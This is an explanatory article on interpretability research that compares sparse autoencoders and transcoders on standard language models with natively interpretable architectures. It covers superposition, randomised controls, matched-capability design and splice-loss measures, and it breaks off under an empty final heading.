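# Experiments that compare sparse autoencoders on standard language models with language models built to be interpretable

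## Two ways to get readable units from a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Interpretability researchers try to explain how the network makes its predictions, which requires parts small enough to describe in words. They can get such parts in two ways. Post-hoc decomposition splits a trained model's internal activity or weights into simpler pieces, and the best-known tool for this is the sparse autoencoder. The other way is to change the architecture or training so that the model's own parts are readable, which produces a natively interpretable model.

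Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer reads from this list and adds to it. A layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one token at a time and is made of neurons, often thousands of them. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers it reads and passes it through a nonlinear function. The result, called the neuron's activation, sets how strongly the neuron adds its own fixed vector to the stream. In a standard (dense) model, nearly all weights are nonzero and most neurons can be active at once.

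### Why neurons respond to unrelated things

Neurons are the obvious units to read, but most neurons in dense models are hard to label because they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. A neuron with one describable meaning, such as one that fires only on closing quotation marks, is called monosemantic and is easier to label.

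The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) developed using very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, such as the language of a text. Under the hypothesis, each feature is a direction in the space of activations. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. A network with more features than neurons can therefore represent the features along nearly perpendicular directions, with some interference between them.

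The crosstalk is easy to write down. Let feature $i$ have direction $w_i$, of length one, and be present with strength $f_i$. The activation vector is then $x = \sum_i f_i w_i$, and a later layer that reads off feature $i$ with a dot product gets

$$w_i \cdot x = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j \,(w_i \cdot w_j).$$

The sum on the right is interference. It is zero when the directions are perpendicular, and it stays small when few other features are present. So superposition is useful when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

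Elhage and colleagues showed this with five features of unequal importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers as each neighbour at a strength of about 0.31, which the nonlinearity has to filter out.

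Each neuron is one axis of this space, so if there are more features than axes, some features must share a neuron. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) presents this as a pigeonhole argument, with three colours in two dimensions as the simplest case. In its full picture, there are far more features than neurons, but the number of features active at once is far smaller than the number of neurons.

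Elhage and colleagues were wary of generalising from toy networks. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) ran a test closer to real language in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained a small language model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP, of which only eight may fire on any token. They then trained a dense MLP of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of these layers. For each dense neuron, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of what it responded to. Dense neuron 310, for instance, combined a sparse neuron that fires on "own" and is tied to body-part words as continuations with others that fire on "they", "together" and "upon", each tied to its own unrelated continuations. The experiment shows that compressing many features into few neurons produces polysemantic neurons. But it deliberately compressed a single layer of a tiny model, so it leaves open how much of the polysemanticity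 in large models has the same origin.

Neurons are also somewhat more readable than their reputation suggests. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that, in Google's open model Gemma 3 4B, the contexts in which a neuron fires most strongly are about as coherent as those of the units that a post-hoc tool learns. The neuron's meaning is less clear across the wider range of its weaker activations.

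### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If superposition is roughly right, the features are still present in the activations, only out of line with the neurons, and a suitable tool might recover them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a wide network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active parts at a time. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use this form:

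$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $x$ is an activation vector with $d$ entries. The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ and multiplies by the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ to produce $n$ scores, where $n$ is usually much larger than $d$. The TopK gate keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder adds up the $k$ matching columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, each scaled by its score, to form the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts the matrices to reduce the squared error $\mathcal{L}$. Earlier SAEs instead used a ReLU, which turns negative scores into zero, and added a penalty $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$ on the total size of the scores, which had the side effect of shrinking all of them.

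A latent is one of the $n$ entries of $z$, together with its encoder row, which determines when it fires, and its decoder column, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. A person or another language model describes what a latent means only after training, by looking at the texts on which it fires. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and 7% of these were dead, meaning they did not fire once in 10 million tokens. The reconstruction also loses information. Replacing GPT-4's original activations with it raised the prediction loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the pretraining compute.

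An SAE describes a state of the model and leaves out the step that produced it. A transcoder is a sparse, wide stand-in for the step itself. It takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict that layer's output:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{out}}\,z + b_{\text{out}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2$$

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used the ReLU-and-penalty version. They preferred transcoders because the direct effect of one latent on a latent in a later layer is the earlier latent's activation multiplied by the dot product of that latent's output vector and the later latent's input vector. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input. With SAEs, the effect has to pass through the original MLP, where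 it changes from input to input. An SAE experiment on one prompt might show that a latent for Polish surnames activates some later latent, but not whether English surnames would activate it too.

### Models built to be readable

Natively interpretable models build the constraint into the language model itself. Weight-sparse transformers hold most weights at zero during training, so each neuron has few connections. In the sparsest models from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025), about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Activation-sparse MLPs keep their weights dense and limit how many neurons can fire at once. The layer in the children's-story model of Korznikov and colleagues computes $V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x))$. This is almost the same equation as a transcoder's, but here it defines the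 model's own layer instead of approximating an existing one.

Backpack models, from *Backpack Language Models* (2023), give every word several fixed sense vectors and predict the next word from a weighted sum of the sense vectors in the context. An ordinary transformer computes the weights, so part of the model is still hard to interpret. Concept-bottleneck language models tie internal units to named concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to text classification and generation. In the version the company Guide Labs describes in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, every prediction passes through a concept module, and each output score is a linear function of the concept activations.

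Mixtures of many small experts divide a layer into sub-networks in the hope that each will specialise. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) reports that experts became more monosemantic as their number grew, though this was measured on image classes. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) links monosemantic features to specialised experts in toy models. These results are only weak evidence about language models.

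### Circuits, ablation and faithfulness

A behaviour usually involves several units, so reading them individually is not enough to explain it. A circuit is the subset of units and connections proposed to carry out one behaviour, such as closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

To test a circuit, researchers use ablation: they remove the information that a unit carries and see what changes. They either set the unit to zero or, in mean ablation, fix it at its average activation so that it no longer varies with the input. A circuit is sufficient if the behaviour survives when they ablate everything outside it, and necessary if the behaviour breaks down when they ablate only the circuit. Korznikov and colleagues gave their model a sentence about a hungry boy who went looking for something to eat, cut off before "eat". The model gave "eat" a probability of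 0.98. Eleven neurons alone preserved 95% of that probability. When the researchers set those eleven to zero and left all other MLP neurons intact, 20% of it remained.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the unmodified model computes. Scores like the 95% above are often called faithfulness too, but they are proxies for it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with a redundant pathway can lose a part it normally uses and still perform as before. Post-hoc circuits carry the further risk that a circuit made of latents can describe the SAE or transcoder accurately but misdescribe the underlying model.

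### The question and why it is contested

At equal capability and equal effort, which route lets a person predict, change and audit the model better?

Equal capability matters because a weak model can be easy to read. When Gao and colleagues set more weights to zero in a transformer of fixed size, its circuits shrank and its predictions got worse. Researchers often address this by comparing a loss-matched pair, two models with the same next-token prediction loss on the same data. Effort covers the compute for training the model or the SAE and the hours people spend labelling units and tracing connections.

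Predicting a model means using an explanation of its parts to work out what it will do on inputs nobody has tried. In the weight-sparse work, for example, the researchers correctly predicted from a circuit for counting nested brackets that very long lists would cause the model to make errors. Changing a model means editing a unit and getting the intended effect with little damage elsewhere. Auditing a model means looking for behaviour that the developer has not pointed out, such as a hidden goal. A method can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the others. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who surveyed 138 studies of SAEs, strictly distinguish a feature's usefulness from its faithfulness, and note that a feature can remain useful for controlling a model even when the account of its mechanism is wrong.

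The main advantage of post-hoc tools is that they apply to models that already exist, including the ones people use, and only the tool needs training. The usual objection is that they may describe artefacts of the tool rather than the model. An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations accurately from few latents, which doesn't require those latents to be the model's own working parts. Gao and colleagues point out in their work on GPT-4 that an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent could reconstruct everything perfectly, using one latent per activation vector, and explain nothing. SAEs in use are far from that limit, but it shows that low reconstruction error alone doesn't prove the latents are the model's working parts. Lamsiyah and colleagues also cite experiments in which SAEs on models with randomised weights got interpretability scores similar, in several settings, to those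 on trained models.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in the later layers of the models they studied, about half of all transcoder latent activity came from latents that closely match a single MLP neuron. These latents recurred when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start. The other latents varied more from run to run, which seems to count against them, but they are hardly noise. For two-word phrases, the best-matching latent fired on the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, while the best-matching neuron almost never did.

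Artefacts are less of a problem in a native model, because its units are the parts that do the computing rather than a reconstruction of them. But those units may still be hard to read. An activation-sparse MLP guarantees that only a few neurons fire, but experiments have to test whether those neurons mean anything to a person. In the weight-sparse models, circuits for harder tasks still contain polysemantic units. These models also need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of dense models of similar capability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever reach the frontier. Guide Labs rejects the idea that making a model interpretable must make it less capable. Its paper *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that capability and interpretability improved together over three orders of magnitude of training compute, but this is a developer's claim about its own models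 and needs outside checks.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) presents sparse training as a complement to post-hoc analysis. One hope is that researchers can learn from small readable models what to look for in large dense ones. This depends on the two kinds of model working in similar ways, which is uncertain.

Several kinds of experiment are relevant to the comparison. Researchers train loss-matched pairs of models and check how well people or language models can describe single units in each. They run SAEs and transcoders on models whose units they already know and measure how many the tools recover. They compare the sizes of the smallest circuits for a given behaviour, or the number of bits needed for a full explanation, and test whether the small circuits are faithful. Feature benchmarks score units on a fixed set of tasks, while steering and debiasing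 experiments edit units and measure both the intended effect and the damage. In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden objective into a model and another team tries to find it without being told what it is.

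## Comparison arms and control conditions

A full comparison of the two routes needs four arms, plus random controls for each of them.

| Arm | Model | What the analyst reads |
|---|---|---|
| a | dense | its own neurons |
| b | dense | latents of an SAE or transcoder |
| c | natively interpretable | its own units |
| d | natively interpretable | latents of an SAE or transcoder |
| e | random versions of a to d | the same kind of unit as in the arm being checked |

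Comparing arm c, the model built to be interpretable, with arm b, the dense model with an SAE, at equal capability and equal effort answers the question of how the two routes compare. Comparing c with a, the dense model without an SAE, shows how much easier a model's own parts become to read when training constrains them, but it leaves out the SAE that anyone analysing a dense model would use.

Comparing d with c tests whether an SAE adds anything to the native units. If SAE latents on the native model have clearer meanings than its neurons, some features are probably still spread over several neurons. If the latents are no clearer, the neurons may already be good units, although a badly tuned SAE would give the same result.

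### What the published pairs compare

Published studies of matched models mostly compare the interpretable model (arm c) with the standard model's own neurons and channels (arm a). Gao and colleagues pruned a weight-sparse model and a dense model of comparable loss to the smallest circuits for 20 Python tasks. The weight-sparse circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. Both models' circuits used the model's own neurons and channels as nodes, so the study had no SAE arm (arm b). Gao and colleagues mention earlier circuits built from SAE latents, which had thousands of nodes, but those can't serve as arm b because they came from other models and covered other behaviours.

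The 2026 Sparse Transformer study comes closer to the full design. Korznikov and colleagues measured an autointerp score, which is how well a language model can predict when a unit fires from a written description of it. The sparse model's neurons scored 0.866, and those of a loss-matched dense model scored 0.605. The researchers also scored a dense model with equally wide MLPs to check that the gain came from sparsity rather than width. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer of the sparse model, as arm d requires, but used them to measure how closely the latents matched the neurons, not which were easier to read. Their comparison of readability scores doesn't include an SAE on a dense model (arm b), so it doesn't test c against b at matched loss. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoder latents with neurons in the same dense models, which is b against a.

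A score from another study is a poor substitute for the missing number. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports an autointerp score of 0.90 for an SAE on Google's Gemma 2 2B, with the same judge model, GPT-4o-mini. That is slightly above the native model's 0.866, but Gemma is a general-purpose model and the native model was trained only on children's stories. The judge also classified 100 passages per unit in one study and 20 in the other. A more serious problem is that an SAE whose output directions stayed close to their random starting values scored 0.88, so the same comparison would also put a nearly random dictionary ahead of the native model.

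### SAEs on randomised models

The latents of an SAE might look meaningful because of something the model learned or because of structure already in the text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on each model and on randomised copies of it. One copy was the model at initialisation. In two others, they replaced the trained weights with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, but one of these kept the trained vectors that represent tokens at the input and output. As a negative control, they kept the trained weights but gave every occurrence of a token a new random input vector.

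For each of 100 latents per SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description and then judged whether marked tokens in other passages were ones on which the latent fired. These judgements were used to calculate autointerp scores. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the negative control stayed near chance. The trained and randomised scores differed more in the smallest models. Training the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results on the two models tested. The scores were also insensitive to SAE quality. On the one-billion-parameter model, an SAE with very few latents, only four of them active at a time, reconstructed activations much worse but got similar scores.

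One possible explanation is that the input is already sparse. If a token's vector is a superposition of features, it can be written $x = Dz$, with the feature directions as the columns of $D$ and their mostly zero strengths in $z$. A random weight matrix $W$ turns it into

$$Wx = (WD)\,z.$$

The random layer changes the directions but not $z$, so an SAE can find the same sparse pattern after the layer as before it. In toy experiments, random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues do not establish which effect matters more in transformers.

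The latents did differ in ways the average score did not capture. Those in the randomised models tended to fire on a single token. One fired on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, and the language model described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. To measure this tendency, the researchers computed the entropy $-\sum_t p_t \log p_t$, where $p_t$ is the share of a latent's activation that falls on token $t$. It is zero for a latent that fires on only one token. In the trained models entropy rose with depth, while the randomised models generally had lower entropy and no such rise. Only the trained model had latents that fired on many tokens and still matched their descriptions.

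This supports Heap and colleagues' argument that SAEs may still find learned features that an average score doesn't show. They add that a random network computes something, since it preserves the sparse structure of its input, and an SAE might describe that computation accurately. They also cite two results in which trained models did better than random ones, one with one-layer transformers and one with models of board games. A random network is therefore a useful baseline, but how it compares with a trained one depends on the model and the measure.

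### SAEs with random parts

A trained model can also be paired with a partly random SAE. The baselines in *Sanity Checks* keep the SAE's size and sparsity and only restrict what it may learn. This makes them harder to beat than the simpler dictionaries in an earlier Alignment Forum post, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, which scored features from sparse coding against directions from standard statistical methods such as principal component analysis.

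Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 feature directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave every SAE the correct number of latents and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, which picks the largest scores across a batch of tokens instead of token by token, recovered three of the 3,200.

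They then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with some parts fixed at random values. The table gives means over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents.

| SAE | Explained variance | Single-latent probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder directions kept near their random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder frozen at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
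| Encoder frozen at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Probing finds the latent that best separates texts with a property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, then measures how accurately that latent alone classifies new texts. Chance accuracy is 0.5. The editing test swaps latent values between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo" and checks whether the model changes the country it gives for Paris but still gives the same language.

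Korznikov and colleagues write that the baselines "match" full training, which overstates how well the baselines did. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the fully trained SAE had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, and it scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Training helps, but less than one would expect if these scores mainly reflected discovered features.

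Raw scores can be misleading because an SAE that has learned nothing can score almost as well as a trained one. On Llama 3 8B, a frozen-decoder SAE collapsed, with zero explained variance and probing performance exactly at chance. It still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE.

The baseline that looks strongest keeps its decoder directions near their random starting values, but those directions can still move toward real features. Each one only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. A direction $d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$, where $r$ is the random start and $f$ is a feature at right angles to it, meets this requirement and still has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. When the researchers raised the minimum to 0.95, which cuts that overlap to about 0.31, editing fell only to 0.681 and probing to 0.637. These results weaken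 the objection that the baseline isn't random enough, but they don't rule it out.

With a frozen decoder, the SAE still learns when each latent fires, which is what an autointerp description tries to capture. Freezing the encoder is therefore a cleaner test of readability, and in that condition only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

Another objection is that SAEs may represent concepts through groups of latents, so tests of single latents could miss what they have learned. Korznikov and colleagues reply that people label and edit latents one at a time, and that the best baseline trailed by only 3.0–7.9% even when a probe could use five latents. They present their results as a criticism of the measures rather than a verdict on SAEs. They did not test transcoders.

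### Controls for each arm

Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that randomising the host model and randomising parts of the SAE test different sources of apparent interpretability. Arm b needs both controls. Arm d also needs both, because an SAE that scores well on a random transformer may well score well on a native model, whatever that model's neurons are like.

The native units also need a control, which is easy to forget because the analyst reads them directly, without a tool such as an SAE. The Sparse Transformer study lists random guessing as the chance level for its readability scores. The same architecture before training would be a better baseline. An untrained activation-sparse MLP applies random projections and keeps the largest results, much as the frozen-encoder SAE does, so some of its neurons would probably get respectable scores. The difference between 0.866 and that unknown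 baseline would measure how much readability came from training. The dense neurons of arm a need the same check.

Randomised models are not useful controls for measures that depend on behaviour, because they predict text badly whatever the analyst does to them. A simple control for circuits is to ablate an equal number of randomly chosen neurons in the trained model, as Korznikov and colleagues did for their 11-neuron example.

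### Equal search effort

An arm can do better because its researchers spent more effort tuning it. SAEs are sensitive to their settings. In a synthetic experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, TopK SAEs recovered 98.4% of the known features with 20 active latents and 23.4% with 50. The main Sparse Transformer model came from a grid of 35 models with different widths and sparsities, so comparing it with one SAE on default settings would favour the Sparse Transformer. Each arm should get the same number of tuning runs, chosen by the same rule on data that the final test doesn't use.

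A comparison can also favour the baselines. In *Sanity Checks*, each frozen baseline used the better of two kinds of random initialisation, while the fully trained SAE had only one, which gives the baselines a slight advantage. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues also discuss a test of steering a model's output language, where ordinary activation directions scored 84.5 and SAE latents scored 42.3. They don't attribute the gap to the SAE itself, because the two methods used different layers, chosen from different sets of options.

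The same labelling budget can cover very different fractions of the units in each arm. A thousand labels cover 12% of the neurons in a Sparse Transformer layer but only 1.4% of the 73,728 latents in the Gemma SAE. This puts the SAE at a disadvantage if someone has to find a particular concept by reading labels. If the test automatically picks the best-matching unit, the SAE has the advantage, because its larger dictionary produces more chance matches. The experiment should therefore fix both the number of units searched and the number labelled in each arm.

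Controlling for analyst time matters most when comparing circuits. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple, spent about a researcher-day interpreting each one, and removed leftover nodes by hand. Analysts studying a dense model with an SAE should get the same amount of time on the same tasks, and hours spent on abandoned explanations should count too.

### Seeds, blinding and preregistration

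With one training run per arm, a lucky initialisation can look like an effect of the architecture. All 35 Sparse Transformer models share a seed and data order, which removes one source of difference but doesn't show how much the scores would vary on a rerun. Testing 100 neurons from one model reduces the uncertainty about that model only. In arm b, both the dense model and its SAE start from random weights, so the arm needs several dense models with several SAEs on each. Variation between seeds can be large compared with the effect being measured. In the Gemma probing test, the standard deviation across three seeds was 0.026 for the fully trained SAE, and its lead over the frozen decoder was 0.029.

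Analysts who expect the native model to be readable may look harder for meaning in its units. Blinding guards against this bias: analysts read units from all arms in one shuffled set, with the same display and no model names. Including units from the random controls would also show how readily analysts find meaning where little exists. Blinding works less well for circuits, because a weight-sparse circuit is easy to recognise from its few connections. One remedy is to have one group write the explanations and give a second group only the predictions drawn from them to score against the model.

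Preregistration means publishing the tasks, the main measure and the rules for excluding units before seeing results. The measure has to be fixed early because a researcher who picked it afterwards could choose which outcome to report. In the Gemma figures, the fully trained SAE beats the one kept near its random start by 0.067 on explained variance but loses to it by 0.008 on causal editing. Tasks have to be fixed early too, because choosing them after seeing which native circuits look simple would favour the native model, while choosing concepts because an SAE already has a clear latent for them would favour the SAE.

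## Matching capability between a dense model read through an autoencoder and a natively sparse model

These controls don't help much if one model predicts text worse than the other. But capability has no single measure, and models that match on one usually differ on others. The dense arm is also hard to match because the model people use and the version of it that an SAE describes make different predictions.

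### What to hold equal

Most studies match models on pretraining loss, which is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens in a large text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats, so a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69 nats. Pretraining loss can detect very small differences between models, but it is only comparable between models that are tested on the same text and use the same tokenizer.

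Downstream accuracy, the score on tests such as multiple-choice questions, is closer to what users want from a model, but small research models often score near chance. Total parameters, nonzero parameters, training compute and inference compute (the compute used to run the finished model) measure the resources needed to reach a given capability. They matter because a readable model that takes a hundred times as much compute to run is not an equal alternative.

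The Sparse Transformer study shows how far these measures can diverge. Korznikov and colleagues matched their main sparse model on loss with a dense model that has an eighth as many MLP neurons. The first two rows of the table describe the whole models, and the rest compare one MLP layer of each. The weight and multiplication counts follow from the layer sizes.

| Measure | Dense | Sparse | Sparse relative to dense |
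|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | about 1.47 | about 1.47 | equal |
| Training tokens | 4.9 billion | 4.9 billion | equal |
| Weights | 0.52 million | 4.2 million | 8 times |
| Neurons that can fire on one token | 1,024 | 8 | 1/128 |
| Multiplications per token | 0.52 million | 2.1 to 4.2 million | 4 to 8 times |

The lower figure for multiplications holds only if the software skips silent neurons when it computes the layer's output. The model still has to score all 8,192 neurons to find the eight with the largest scores. If the researchers had matched the models on number of weights or compute instead, they would have needed a wider dense model, which would have had a lower loss than the sparse one.

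Counting only nonzero parameters favours weight-sparse models. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, a model with ten million nonzero weights has ten billion weights in total, and ordinary dense software computes with all of them. Researchers also have to decide how to count the parts that stay dense. Gao and colleagues gave their weight-sparse models a dense table that scores how likely each token is to follow another, so that the sparse weights don't have to memorise these frequencies. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, which is a lot for models that the researchers found hard to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

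How much training compute each approach needs depends on whether the dense model's original training is counted. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote all 48 attention and MLP matrices of OpenAI's GPT-2 Small as products of two sparse matrices. They also trained a weight-sparse model from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, 26.77 million. After fine-tuning, the rewritten GPT-2 had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for the weight-sparse model. The rewriting and fine-tuning took 20.6 million tokens, while training from scratch took 2.884 billion. The smaller figure excludes the text on which OpenAI trained GPT-2, which a developer deciding which kind of model to train would have to count unless they already had a dense model.

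This experiment tested only mild sparsity. About 32% of the weights were nonzero, compared with 0.1% in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues. Yan and colleagues also switched off the activation sparsity that Gao and colleagues had used. The fine-tuning trained the model to predict the next token, not to reproduce GPT-2's outputs, so the rewritten model may match the natively sparse model on loss without computing what GPT-2 computes.

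### Splicing an SAE into the model

An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, and splicing shows how much the imperfection matters for the model's predictions. Researchers run the dense model on some text and record its loss, $L_{\text{orig}}$. They run it again on the same text, but at the layer the SAE reads, they replace each activation vector $x$ with the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The later layers continue from $\hat{x}$ as if nothing had happened, and the researchers record the new loss, $L_{\text{splice}}$. The added loss is

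$$\Delta L = L_{\text{splice}} - L_{\text{orig}}.$$

To put this number on a scale, many studies do a third run in which they set the activations at that layer to zero. This gives a loss $L_{\text{zero}}$, and the fraction of loss recovered is

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{splice}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}}}.$$

Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a page on a public site for browsing SAEs, covers an SAE with 16,384 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The model's loss is 2.94 originally, 3.05 with the SAE spliced in and 12.44 with ablation. Splicing in the SAE therefore adds 0.11 nats and recovers 99% of the loss.

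The 99% figure makes the SAE look better than it is, because the baseline is a model with its residual stream set to zero. That model is nearly useless, so even a poor reconstruction recovers most of the difference in loss. Gao and colleagues made this point in 2024 about their SAE for GPT-4, which recovered 98.2% of the loss even though splicing it in raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with 10% of the pretraining compute.

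The missing information has a simple form. Any activation can be written as

$$x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error term, the part of the activation that the latents leave out. If researchers add $\varepsilon$ back during the forward pass, the model behaves exactly as before. But $\varepsilon$ is a dense vector with no labelled parts, so the explanation then has a hole in it at every token.

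### Converting added loss into compute

An added loss of 0.1 nats sounds small. To see what it amounts to, suppose that the loss of a dense model falls with training compute $C$ as

$$L(C) = E + R\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{-a}.$$

Here $E$ is the loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable. $C_0$ is the compute that went into the model under study, and $R$ is that model's reducible loss, the part that more compute could still remove. A splice that adds $\Delta L$ raises the reducible loss from $R$ to $R + \Delta L$. Solving for the compute at which an ordinary model would have the same loss gives

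$$\frac{C}{C_0} = \left(1 + \frac{\Delta L}{R}\right)^{-1/a}.$$

If a hypothetical model has a reducible loss of 1.0 nat and an exponent of 0.05, a splice that adds 0.1 nats makes it predict only as well as a model trained on $1.1^{-20}$, or about 15%, of the compute. A small increase in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute because loss falls slowly as compute grows.

The result is sensitive to the assumed reducible loss and exponent. With a reducible loss of 2.0 nats, the same spliced model matches one trained with 38% of the compute, and with an exponent of 0.1 the figure is 39%. A study that reports equivalent compute should therefore measure the scaling curve on models of the same family and also report the added loss in nats.

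The GPT-4 figure also needs careful interpretation. The researchers measured it by replacing the activations at one layer, five-sixths of the way through the network, with the SAE's reconstruction, and they used passages of only 64 tokens. They had also trained the SAE on squared error alone, and newer training methods do better.

### Newer training methods

Squared error depends only on the size of an error, but errors of the same size can affect the model's predictions very differently depending on their direction. End-to-end training corrects for this by adding a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the spliced model's next-token probabilities are from the original's. The method takes a lot of compute because every training step has to run the language model and pass gradients back through it.

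Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that a short finetune at the end captures most of the benefit. He trained SAEs on squared error as usual and switched for the last 25 million tokens to

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\Big),$$

resetting $\alpha$ on each batch so that the two terms carried equal weight. This cut the added loss by 20–50% on Gemma 2 2B and on a small Pythia model. In the hypothetical example above, it would leave 0.05 to 0.08 nats and raise the equivalent compute from 15% to between 21% and 38%. The finetune worked less well for very sparse SAEs. With only 20 active latents, it had not converged and did worse than end-to-end training throughout.

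Karvonen also tried adding small trainable adapters to the language model or after the SAE. Each adapter reduced the loss by itself, but combining one with the finetune gained almost nothing further, which suggests that the adapters and the finetune correct the same easily fixed error. If so, part of the splice loss of older SAEs comes from their training rather than from features that their latents miss. A lower splice loss doesn't make the latents better for every purpose, though, since some scores on a benchmark of practical tasks rose after the finetune and others fell.

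McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, used the same kind of finetune for a select few of the SAEs and transcoders that Google released for its Gemma 3 models. Their objective has an adjustable weight $\beta$ on the KL term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\mathrm{KL}}{1+\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0$ this is ordinary training on squared error (MSE), and with $\beta = 1$ it is Karvonen's objective. Most of the SAEs in the suite did not get this treatment, so two studies of the same Gemma model can report quite different capability losses for the dense arm depending on which SAE they use.

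Reconstruction error is a poor substitute for splice loss when comparing different methods. For SAEs of one design and sparsity, Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between squared error and added loss on GPT-2 and GPT-4, but at the same squared error, TopK SAEs added less loss than the other types they tried. On Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons of each MLP and passed the result through a trained linear map. This replacement had much higher reconstruction error than transcoders but matched the original model's predictions better, measured by KL divergence. They trained the map partly on KL divergence, which may account for some of its lead over transcoders trained on squared error alone.

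Larger language models may also lose more capability when read through an SAE. Within the GPT-4 family, Gao and colleagues found that larger models needed SAEs with more latents to reach the same squared error when the number of active latents stayed fixed. Splice losses measured on small models could therefore underestimate how much capability large ones lose.

### Whether the dense arm should pay for splicing

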